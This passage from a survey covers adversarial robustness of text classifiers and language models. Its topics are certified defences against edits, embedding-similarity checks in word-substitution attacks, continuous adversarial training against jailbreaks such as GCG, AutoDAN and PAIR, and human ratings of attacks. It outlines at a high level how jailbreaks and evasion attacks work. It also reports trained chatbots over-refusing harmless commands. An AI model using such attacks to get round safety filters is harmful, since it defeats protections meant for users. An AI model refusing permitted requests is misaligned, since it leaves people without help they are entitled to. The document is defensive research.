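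At p = 0.995, the detector is both correct and certified against any 128 single-byte edits on 91 percent of files. The median certified radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06 percent of a file, but small edits matter in this field. In a widely used set of hand-written detection rules, 83 percent of matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could presumably have evaded each of those matches by changing only those bytes.

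Huang and colleagues also show how to strengthen the guarantee for malicious files. Because malware writers gain only when a malicious file is classified as harmless, the detector can require less than half of the vote to call a file malicious. This raises the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, at the same accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large implies a threshold of roughly 5 percent, which limits the radius for harmless files to about 11 bytes.

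### Certificates for reviews, news and spam

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied the method to ordinary text, counting edits in words. With more than two labels, r edits can lower the winner's score by up to 1 − p^r and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the certificate holds while the gap between the two scores is more than 2(1 − p^r). Their base classifier is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million parameters in its base version, far smaller than the models behind current chatbots. They tried deletion rates of 80, 90 and 95 percent, and the table gives the best of the three for each collection of texts.

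| Texts and task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News: topic of a news item | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB: is a film review favourable? | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin: is an email spam? | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN: is a news article unreliable? | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
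| SatNews: is a news article unreliable? | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

These tasks need surprisingly little text. RoBERTa recognises spam almost as well from about 23 words of a 228-word email as from the whole message, because the signs of spam are spread throughout. Accuracy falls most on film reviews, where Huang and colleagues suggest that a verdict can depend on a single word such as "not".

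The earlier method RanMASK replaces words with a blank marker instead of deleting them. Its guarantee covers only substitutions, so it no longer holds if a single word is inserted. On the five collections, its median radii equal CERT-ED's or are one word smaller, but an edit-distance ball contains many more texts than a substitution ball of the same radius. On SatNews, at equal accuracy, CERT-ED's guarantee covers up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK's.

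A fixed deletion rate suits texts of only one length. At 90 percent, a copy of a 20-word review keeps two words and a copy of a 1,000-word review keeps a hundred, which is more than the classifier needs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length so that copies of long texts keep roughly the same number of words. Its settings for Yelp, a set of business reviews with one to five stars, keep about 13 words. A 1,000-word review therefore loses 98.7 percent of its words, which raises the largest possible radius against substitutions from 6 words to 52.

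Insertions and deletions are harder to cover because they change the length of the text, which determines the deletion rate. Copies of the original and the altered text are then made with different deletion rates, so the simple bound no longer applies. Huang and colleagues derive a replacement bound and check it for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r.

Variable rates increase the certified radius, but from a low base. On Yelp, the mean radius rises from 0.75 words with a fixed rate to 0.99 with a variable rate, counting misclassified reviews as zero. Accuracy falls from 58.57 to 56.98 percent, compared with 69.25 percent for RoBERTa without smoothing. Across four datasets, the variable-rate methods raise the mean radius by more than half on average.

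### A guarantee without sampling

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids both the voting and the 5 percent chance of error. It uses a Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the input is a text, the unit is one character edit, and the output is the margin, which is the winning label's score minus a rival's. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, a text with margin m keeps its label for up to m/G edits, rounded down.

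Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound G by computing a bounding constant for each layer of the network and multiplying the constants. The inner layers handle sequences of vectors, so edit distance doesn't apply to them directly. Their method uses a related distance in which replacing one vector with another adds the size of their difference, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's size. During training, they divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. They can then compute the certified radius from a single run of the model.

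The network is tiny, with one convolutional layer that scans ten characters at a time and has about 150,000 weights. It classifies 74.80 percent of AG-News items correctly, and the proof certifies 38.80 percent against one character edit and 13.93 percent against two. Brute force is still possible at one edit, and it shows that 62.07 percent of items keep the right answer whatever character the attacker changes. The proof therefore misses more than a third of the items that are robust to one edit, but it takes about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds for brute force.

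Enforcing the constraint lowers accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a network of this type trained normally reaches 87.2 percent accuracy, but none of its predictions can be certified. With the constraint, accuracy drops to 66.6 percent and the certified share is 7.2 percent. In another experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised a large G during training instead. One of the resulting models was accurate on 56.2 percent of sentences and certified on 55.7 percent, because it gave nearly every sentence the same answer. A classifier that ignores its input is perfectly robust, so the certified share is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

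LipsLev doesn't extend to transformers, the type of network behind RoBERTa and most large language models. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and a tokeniser converts the characters into tokens before the network processes them.

### A limit set by the task

Better proofs would enlarge some of these radii, but language also limits how large they can be. Suppose two texts are k edits apart and have different correct answers. If a model answers both correctly, its true radii at the two texts must add up to less than k. Otherwise some text between them would lie in both balls, and the model would have to give it both answers.

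The RS-Del paper by Huang and colleagues gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A certificate of radius 1 at either sentence proves that the model gives both the same label, so it must get one of them wrong. A large radius is therefore desirable only where no small edit changes the right answer, as with most spam and most long news articles.

### Permitted substitutes and added text

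A proof can cover any precisely defined set of allowed changes, and some sets fit certain attackers better than a limit on the number of edits. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) gives each word a list of permitted substitutes and lets the attacker replace any number of words. If each word has four substitutes, a 100-word review has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, permitted versions, including the original. If the lists are sound, "likes" can become "enjoys" but not "hates", but the proof does not check whether they are.

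The proof uses interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a toy model that represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and calls a review favourable if 2a − b is positive. Suppose "good" is (0.2, −0.2), "fine" is (0.1, −0.1) and "great" is (0.3, 0.1). Then a ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 and b from −0.2 to 0.1, so the score is at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. This one calculation shows that the score is positive for all three words. The bound is loose because no word combines the lowest a with the highest b, and the lowest score of any of the three words is actually 0.3. In a deep network this looseness builds up from layer to layer, so developers train models to keep the ranges narrow.

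The method needs the lists. If any word could replace any other, the ranges would have to span the whole vocabulary and, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, would then include every sentence of the same length. The method also requires a fixed length, so it cannot handle insertions or deletions.

Guarantees can also cover added text. In 2023, researchers found that appending a string of odd-looking tokens to a forbidden request could make chatbots comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defense called erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a separate model that decides whether a request is harmful. To guard against up to 20 appended tokens, the defender runs the filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions,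 the defender treats the request as harmful.

If the attacker appended at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the 21 versions checked is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original as harmful, the procedure flags the altered request, whatever the attacker appended. This guarantee requires no vote and no assumption about how the filter works.

Defending against insertions at other positions requires more checks. If the attacker can insert one unbroken block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and the resulting text is 100 tokens long, the defender has to check 1,811 versions. If the attacker can instead scatter up to three tokens through the text, the number rises to 166,751.

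The guarantee applies only to harmful requests. A harmless request is flagged if any of its shortened versions looks harmful, and shortening "How do I kill a process in Linux" produces "How do I kill a". If each of 21 checks had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 19 percent of harmless requests would be refused. The guarantee also covers only the filter's verdict, not the chatbot's behaviour, and it holds only if the filter recognises the harmful request before any text is added.

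Still, this allowed set suits its purpose unusually well. The longer text contains the original request word for word, so the verdict should seldom change. An edit-distance ball can include texts whose verdict should change, since a single edit can remove the harmful part of a request.

### A large language model

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so in principle it works on a model that the defender can reach only through a paid interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, tried this with ChatGPT-3.5, for an attacker who may substitute words but not insert or delete them. The procedure has four steps:

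1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance, and the procedure drops the least important to reach a fixed length.
2. For each of 1,000 copies, it keeps a random subset of the remaining words and replaces the others with near-synonyms, most of them from the dictionary database WordNet.
3. It groups the copies by similarity of meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each copy that is left, and the votes determine the answer and the radius.

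The defender must be able to count the answers, which could be sentiments, news categories or final numbers. Free-form replies would differ in wording from copy to copy, so someone would first have to sort them into labels.

Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They bound the change in a score by γ × Δ, where Δ is the largest probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word, the counterpart of 1 − p^r in RS-Del. γ, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the model then changes its answer. RS-Del in effect sets γ to 1, so any smaller value gives a larger radius.

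One limitation of the guarantee is that its radius applies to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the original. Changing one word of the original could alter the ranking and so change several of the words that are kept.

The proof also requires that two copies be identical whenever neither contains a changed word. Blank markers meet this requirement, but CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the removed words. If the attacker has changed "dull" to "fun", copies of the original might contain "boring" where copies of the altered text contain "amusing".

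The proof defines γ as a worst case over all texts, but Wang and colleagues replace it with the winning label's score on the original input. This assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps the changed words. An attacker picks the words on which the answer depends, so the assumption is weakest under attack. Finally, the bound applies to the vote of all the copies, but the algorithm computes the radius from the largest group alone.

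The radii are better read as estimates of the model's stability than as proofs. The result for maths problems also supports this reading. The formal definition permits any one-word substitution, including one number for another, and changing a number in a maths problem usually changes the answer. A model that solves such problems should therefore have a radius of 0 on nearly all of them. An average above 1 means either that the certificates are unsound or that the smoothed model gives the old answer to many problems whose answer has changed.

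The method does help as a practical defence. On Vicuna, an open chatbot model, the TextBugger attack succeeds on 41.3 percent of SST-2 sentences with this method, compared with 52.3 percent with RanMASK.

### Attacks that leave the ball

A model with a certified radius of 2 may still withstand three or more edits, and tests with real attacks show that smoothing often helps well beyond the radius. In the CERT-ED experiments, an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for near-synonyms, cut the accuracy of plain RoBERTa on film reviews to 8 percent. The smoothed model's accuracy fell from 87.9 percent to 54 percent. These results are empirical, so a stronger attack could overturn them. Some are also weaker than they look, because Huang and colleagues count an attack as failed if it runs for more than ten minutes. On SatNews, every run of an attack called Clare hit that limit, so the smoothed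 model's score of 93.2 percent is its accuracy without an attack.

The same results show attacks going beyond the edits that the proof covers. TextFooler succeeded on about a third of the film reviews, which doesn't contradict the certificates because the attack could change more than two words. Huang and colleagues likewise ran six published attacks on their malware detector without a limit on edits. In four of the six, the altered programs were well outside the distance that the method can certify.

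Rewording takes a text furthest from the original in number of edits. A certificate of radius 2 words at "A dull film" would cover "A fun film", which replaces one word, but not "It bored me", which replaces all three.

Raising the deletion rate does not solve this. To cover changes to a share f of the words in an n-word text, the deletion rate p must satisfy p^(f × n) ≥ 0.5, which leaves at most about 0.69/f words in each copy, however long the text is. AdaptDel's 13 words correspond to changes in about 5 percent of a long review. To cover a spammer who rewrites one word in ten, the defender could keep only about seven words per copy. If the spammer rewrites half of the words, the model has to recognise spam from one or two words at a time.

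## Distances between embeddings of words and sentences

Replacing "dull" with either "boring" or "fun" in a film review is a one-word edit, but only "fun" changes the verdict. Researchers hope to tell such edits apart using embeddings. A trained model gives similar vectors to words or sentences that people use in similar ways, so the distance between two vectors might track the difference in meaning.

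Papers on robustness measure embedding distance in three places. Many attacks pick substitutes for a word from its nearest neighbours among word vectors. Many also compute one vector for the original text and one for the altered text, and reject the change if the vectors differ too much. Other papers define a norm ball around the token embeddings inside the model under test. Authors describe all three as closeness in embedding space, but the three measures allow different sets of texts and fail in different ways.

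For words and sentences the usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors u and v and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖u‖ is the L2 length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

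### Synonyms from word vectors

Word vectors such as GloVe come from counts of which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, since a film can be dull or fun, so these vectors often place them close together. In 2016 Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues published counter-fitting, which adjusts existing word vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. TextFooler, one of the attacks in the CERT-ED experiments, uses a word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours as candidate substitutes. Other attacks use BERT, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, to find words that fit the position.

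Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked how many of the candidate replacements in these attacks are synonyms. They took AG-News items that TextFooler had altered and used each of three methods to generate 30 candidates for every replaced word. They sorted the candidates with WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a synonym in the right sense, while "urge" is a synonym only in the sense of pushing for something.

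| Candidates per 30, on average | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Any other word | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting removes antonyms from a word's neighbours, whereas BERT sometimes suggests them because "fun" fits the gap as well as "dull" does. But fewer than 1% of the neighbours that counter-fitting leaves are synonyms in the sense the text uses. TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted embeddings, changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb" in one news item.

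Taking replacements from WordNet is not much safer if the attack ignores word senses. PWWS, one such attack, replaced 26,600 words in the 4,140 items on which it succeeded. Only about 20 percent of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and about 75 percent were synonyms in another sense, such as "lineage" for the "blood" that a scientist had analysed. PWWS changed the classifier's answer on 57 percent of the test items, which Chiang and Lee find unsurprising given the low quality of the replacements.

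WordNet is a strict standard for substitutes, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the large group of other words, some of which may be harmless for the task. For example, "player" is not a synonym of "goalkeeper", but a match report that swaps one for the other is still about sport. The table therefore probably understates the share of acceptable substitutes, at least for sorting news by topic. To avoid cherry-picking, Chiang and Lee printed the first and last successful items for each of four attacks, and a careful reader would notice most of the replacements in them.

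Attacks also filter their candidates by requiring a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a filter separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad substitute, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The filter scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. GloVe gives a word the same vector regardless of its meaning in a sentence, so no threshold on these vectors can detect that a word such as "recommend" has changed its sense.

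The score against other forms of the same word was 0.433, worse than guessing, because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. A stricter threshold therefore favours ungrammatical changes of verb form. One version of TextFooler adds a grammar checker to catch these, but it misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee introduced an average of 4.37 verb errors per item into 1,039 grammatical news items, the checker reported 0.97 errors per item.

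### Similarity of whole sentences

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a whole text into one vector. Attacks most often use the Universal Sentence Encoder, released by Google in 2018, and accept an altered text only if its cosine similarity to the original is above a threshold. This measure is useful because it does not depend on shared words. A good encoder would give "A dull film" and "It bored me" similar vectors.

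To turn cosine similarity into a distance, researchers often subtract it from one. The result is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose that three texts have vectors of length 1 at 0, 45 and 90 degrees: a = (1, 0), b = (0.71, 0.71) and c = (0, 1). The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.71, so b is 0.29 from both a and c. The cosine of 90 degrees is 0, so a and c are 1 apart. The route from a to c through b has length 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58, which is shorter than the direct distance.

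An attack that works in steps can move far from the original text even if every step passes a similarity check. BAE, which uses BERT to suggest changes, compares each new version with the one before it and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.936, which is an angle of at most about 21 degrees. If an attack applied this rule to whole sentences and every change turned the vector the same way by the largest allowed angle, the fifth version would be about 103 degrees from the original, and its similarity to the original would be below zero.

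Cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality. Angles satisfy it (45° + 45° = 90°), and so do straight-line distances between vectors of length 1. Neither gives a metric on texts, because an encoder can assign the same vector to two different texts, which would then be at distance zero.

The thresholds are also hard to compare. Chiang and Lee list the settings of several published attacks:

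| Attack | Text the encoder reads | Compared with | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 7 words on each side of the change | the original | 0.878 |
| BAE | 7 words on each side of the change | the previous version | 0.936 |
| CLARE | 7 words on each side of the change | the original | 0.7 |
| BERT-Attack | the whole text | the original | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset |

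Comparing embeddings of the whole text makes the similarity test easier to pass, because changing one word has less effect on the vector of a longer text. Removing a "not" from a long contract might hardly move the vector. Comparing only the words near the change avoids this problem but misses contradictions with text further away. The literature can also give two thresholds for the same attack; *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives 0.5 for TextFooler.

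The set of changes that a similarity threshold allows depends on the encoder, the stretch of text compared and the cutoff value, unlike a norm ball around an image.

### When the measuring model is wrong

John Morris, sole author of the 2020 paper and lead author of *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, raises a deeper objection, that a sentence encoder is itself a neural network and an attacker can fool it. In one of his examples, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is that two bearded men sit side by side. The attack changed the second sentence from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the model changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts". Both answers were right, but the encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.9 would count the second answer as an error.

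Morris calls an altered text a first-order adversarial example if it keeps the original meaning and fools the model under test. A second-order adversarial example fools the model that measures similarity, whether or not it also fools the model under test. Edit distance may be a poor guide to meaning, but it has no second-order examples because it is an exact count of edits.

As the tested model improves, false successes make up a larger share of its recorded attack successes, so its attack success rate increasingly measures the encoder's faults. Suppose that 1,000 altered texts pass the encoder's similarity check, that 50 of them have changed meaning, and that the model correctly changes its answer on 40 of those 50. Those 40 correct answers are recorded as successful attacks. A weak model that errs on 20 percent of the other 950 texts makes 190 real errors, so about one recorded success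 in six is false. A strong model that errs on 1 percent makes about 10 real errors, so about four in five are false.

To find out how common second-order examples are, Morris attacked the similarity measures directly. His attack replaced at least three words of a text with antonyms from WordNet and searched for combinations that still scored above the threshold. He allowed only antonyms to which the language model GPT-2 assigned a reasonably high probability in that position. For comparison, he ran an ordinary attack with WordNet synonyms on nine classifiers, three for each of three datasets, using the same measure and threshold as a filter. He repeated both attacks over a range of thresholds, with 100 texts from each dataset.

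Morris summarised the results in a score between 0 and 1, which is high if the measure accepts successful synonym attacks at much stricter thresholds than antonym swaps. The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.383 and 0.730. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using BERT's vectors, scored between 0.290 and 0.590. It scored lower than the encoder on all nine classifiers, though by only 0.001 on one of them. At any threshold, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris infers that most adversarial examples in the literature may be real errors by the tested models.

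That inference is probably too generous. He counts every successful synonym attack as a first-order example, but he takes his synonyms from WordNet without checking their sense. Chiang and Lee found that about three in four replacements made this way have the wrong sense. His antonym attack is also only one way to change meaning, so it gives a lower bound on how often an encoder can be fooled.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the encoders are weak. Morris tested both measures on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that, like an attack's input and output, share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave a random pair with the same meaning a higher score than a random pair with different meanings with probability 0.608, where guessing gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, the probability was 0.827.

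Chiang and Lee found the same weakness by replacing between one and ten words in AG-News items, which average 39 words, and tracking the encoder's similarity score. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When the replacements were random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks set their thresholds at 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee explain that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words. Other encoders they tried behaved similarly, though they recommend DiffCSE, which is better at detecting small differences.

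These encoders are several years old, and newer ones may well separate antonyms from synonyms more reliably, which would lower the error rate on typical pairs. But an attack tries many changes and keeps those that pass the filter and alter the answer, so it selects for whatever errors the encoder still makes. Setting the threshold to match human ratings, as Morris and colleagues did, reduces the problem, but the decision still depends on an encoder.

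Similarity of meaning can also be the wrong requirement. Morris's attack changed a film review to say that the film may "displease" those who "hate" loud pop songs, and that "old" science fiction fans, instead of "young" ones, will leave in disgust. This is a second-order example because the meaning has changed but the similarity is still 0.92. The review remains unfavourable, though, so a sentiment classifier should give the same answer.

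### A ball around the token embeddings

The remaining measure uses the embeddings of the model under test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, a method for making BERT-type models more robust, adapt the norm ball from images. Let x be a sentence of n words with embeddings t₁ to tₙ, and x′ an altered sentence with embeddings t′₁ to t′ₙ. Then x′ is an epsilon-bounded adversarial example for a classifier if it meets two conditions:

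- The classifier is right about x and wrong about x′, although a human judge gives both sentences the same answer.
- For every position i, ‖tᵢ − t′ᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε.

They chose this definition because distortion is hard to measure on tokens and because most word-level attacks already limit substitutions by the distance between word vectors. As stated, it covers only real sentences of the same length as the original. It amounts to a list of permitted substitutes for each word, like the lists used to certify robustness to word substitutions. The definition relies on the human judge rather than the distance to guarantee that the right answer stays the same.

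In training, researchers usually drop the requirement that the altered vectors belong to real words, as the InfoBERT method does when it searches for weak points. The allowed set is then the full ball, and almost none of it corresponds to text. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, the embeddings of real tokens at each position are 32,000 isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a ball of any size contains infinitely many other points.

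At commonly used radii, the ball around a prompt may contain no other text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets epsilon for Llama 2 at 5 percent of the average norm of a token embedding. Two vectors of equal norm are that close only if their cosine similarity is above 0.998, and few pairs of different tokens are likely to be so similar.

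Measuring epsilon relative to the size of the embeddings makes sense because a developer could double every embedding and rescale the rest of the network without changing the model's behavior, and a fixed epsilon would then allow only half as much relative change. Even a relative epsilon defines a different allowed set for each model, however, because each model has its own embeddings.

The argument that a norm ball is at least a necessary test fails for an attacker who can only type, because they cannot reach the points inside the ball. It holds for an attacker who has downloaded the model's weights and can skip the tokeniser to feed any vectors into the network, but that attacker has no reason to stay inside the ball. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change, their attack broke every model they tested, including those trained to resist it. Someone with the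 weights could also retrain the model to comply.

### Training inside the ball

The ball's main use is in training. Adversarial training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests that an attack has altered. Attacks that search over tokens need a lot of computation. GCG, an algorithm that finds odd-looking strings to append to a request, tests hundreds of candidates at every step. R2D2, an earlier training method, used GCG to generate its attacks, and even a shortened search needed 2,570 passes through the network for each attack.

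Xhonneux and colleagues search the embedding ball instead, using gradients as in the image work. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), repeats these steps:

1. Take a harmful request x and look up its embeddings E(x).
2. Find a change δ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε at each position i, that makes a specific harmful answer as probable as possible. This takes ten gradient steps.
3. Adjust the weights so that, given E(x) + δ, a refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
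4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Step 2 takes 20 passes through the network, so an attack needs about 128 times less computation than in R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2 on the same hardware.

CAT changes only embedding vectors, to values that don't correspond to any text, but it also helps against attacks written as text. The table gives attack success rates in percent, before and after CAT, on 40 harmful requests that were not used in training. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the attack succeeds.

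| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

With 40 requests, one success changes the rate by 2.5 points, and a true rate of up to about 7 percent could still produce zero successes. The drops in GCG's success rate are far too large to be chance. They also depend on including attacks in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a variant of the method that used no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. The gain against PAIR is much less reliable, and there is none on Phi-3-Mini.

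They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could replace GCG when testing models. Their significance level of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only about four models, apparently all versions of Gemma. The correlation also doesn't show how models respond to attacks that reword the request.

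### What the training costs and misses

*MixAT* (2025) tested CAT against a wider range of attacks and counted a request as successfully attacked if at least one attack worked. By this measure, the success rate was 67.5 percent for a Zephyr model trained with CAT, compared with 100 percent without any defence, and 82.5 percent for a Llama 3 model trained with CAT, compared with 90 percent without any defence.

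The paper's own method moves the centre of the ball. It first rewords the harmful request with stock persuasion techniques, then searches a ball around the embeddings of the reworded text. The results for Zephyr, in percent, separate the effects of the two ingredients:

| What the training attacks consist of | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.5 | 85 | 100 |
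| Ball around the original request (CAT) | 55 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Reworded requests, no ball | 15 | 55 | 77.5 |
| Both, used separately | 15 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Ball around reworded requests (MixAT) | 0 | 12.5 | 15 |

Training on perturbations within a small ball around a request's embeddings protects mainly against strings of odd tokens, while training on reworded requests protects mainly against rewording. Neither alone helps much against an attacker who can try both kinds of attack. A small ball around one wording does not contain any other wording, which is consistent with these results.

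The protection also makes models less helpful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that Phi-3-Mini, after CAT, answered only 65 percent of 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", down from 97.5 percent. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly phrased as commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse that phrasing. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six models and measured how often a judge preferred their replies to those of an older OpenAI model. For Mistral 7B, this rate fell from 91 to 16 percent, while GCG's success rate fell from 74.6 to 7.4 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B, the preference rate fell only from 91 to 77 percent, but GCG still succeeded 20.6 percent of the time.

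Fu and Wang also try to explain why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against changes to text. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, and prove an upper bound on its error under attack that shrinks as the radius of the training ball grows. The result is suggestive, but the attacker's inputs in this setting are also continuous vectors, so the proof does not address the puzzling step from a continuous ball to discrete tokens. A falling upper bound also does not prove that the error itself falls.

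Their theory led them to add a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions. With the penalty, Vicuna 7B's preference rate after training rose from 37 to 65 percent, with slightly weaker protection. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 46 to 30 percent. The penalty may not be the cause of Vicuna's higher rate, because they also gave the safety part of the training less weight than in plain CAT, and changing the penalty's strength made little difference.

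In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarially trained models still comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They argue that training covers the worst case near each example but has too few examples to represent the many ways of asking. They use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer, to write 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, then run continuous adversarial training (CAT) on the 16 most effective. In experiments on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, they report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

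In their version of CAT, Hu and colleagues set the radius of the perturbation ball to infinity and limit the attack only by its number of gradient steps, partly to have one fewer setting to tune. In the image work, the radius limits how far an image can change so that its label stays correct. Hu and colleagues treat a prompt only as a trigger for harmful output, so its meaning can change and they don't need a radius to preserve it.

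## Human judgements of unchanged meaning and unsuspicious text

Researchers use edit counts and embedding thresholds as substitutes for human judgements of whether two texts mean the same thing and whether a text looks as if a program has altered it. Several groups have asked readers to make these judgements about altered texts from published attacks, and found that many of the texts do not meet the conditions that the attacks were supposed to respect.

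The attacked models were small, older classifiers such as BERT, trained to sort reviews or compare sentences, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current language models. The findings about the altered texts remain more relevant, because any test that uses automatically altered text depends on the correct answer staying the same, whichever model is tested.

### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues define a successful attack on a language model as a change that achieves the attacker's goal and meets a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no condition on the original and altered texts. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

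- Meaning: the altered text must mean the same as the original, which rules out "winter's" for "summer's".
- Grammar: the change must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters, usually within a maximum edit distance.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect that anyone has modified the text. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but "gonna" is first recorded in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

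Few attackers need to preserve meaning, grammar and overlap with the original text while also hiding their changes. A plagiarist who wants to get a paper past a plagiarism checker has to keep the grammar correct. Someone who uploads an illegal PDF has no reason to hide the changes, because the readers know about them and care only about the content. Attacks that misspell words don't preserve grammar, and those that paraphrase whole sentences don't preserve overlap.

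The constraint on meaning is there to keep the correct answer the same, and it usually does. But the answer can change while the meaning stays the same if the task depends on something else, such as telling Modern from Early Modern English. It is more common for the meaning to change while the correct answer stays the same. Ratings of meaning and ratings of the correct label therefore measure different things, and studies of readers disagree partly because some asked for one and some for the other.

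### Ratings of two published attacks

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both had high reported success rates against classifiers that label reviews as favourable or unfavourable. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers drew 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. They showed each one beside its original to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

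Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

LanguageTool, a program that checks grammar against thousands of rules, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's examples and 32 percent of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, it counted 294 cases of "a" before a plural noun, compared with 20 in the originals.

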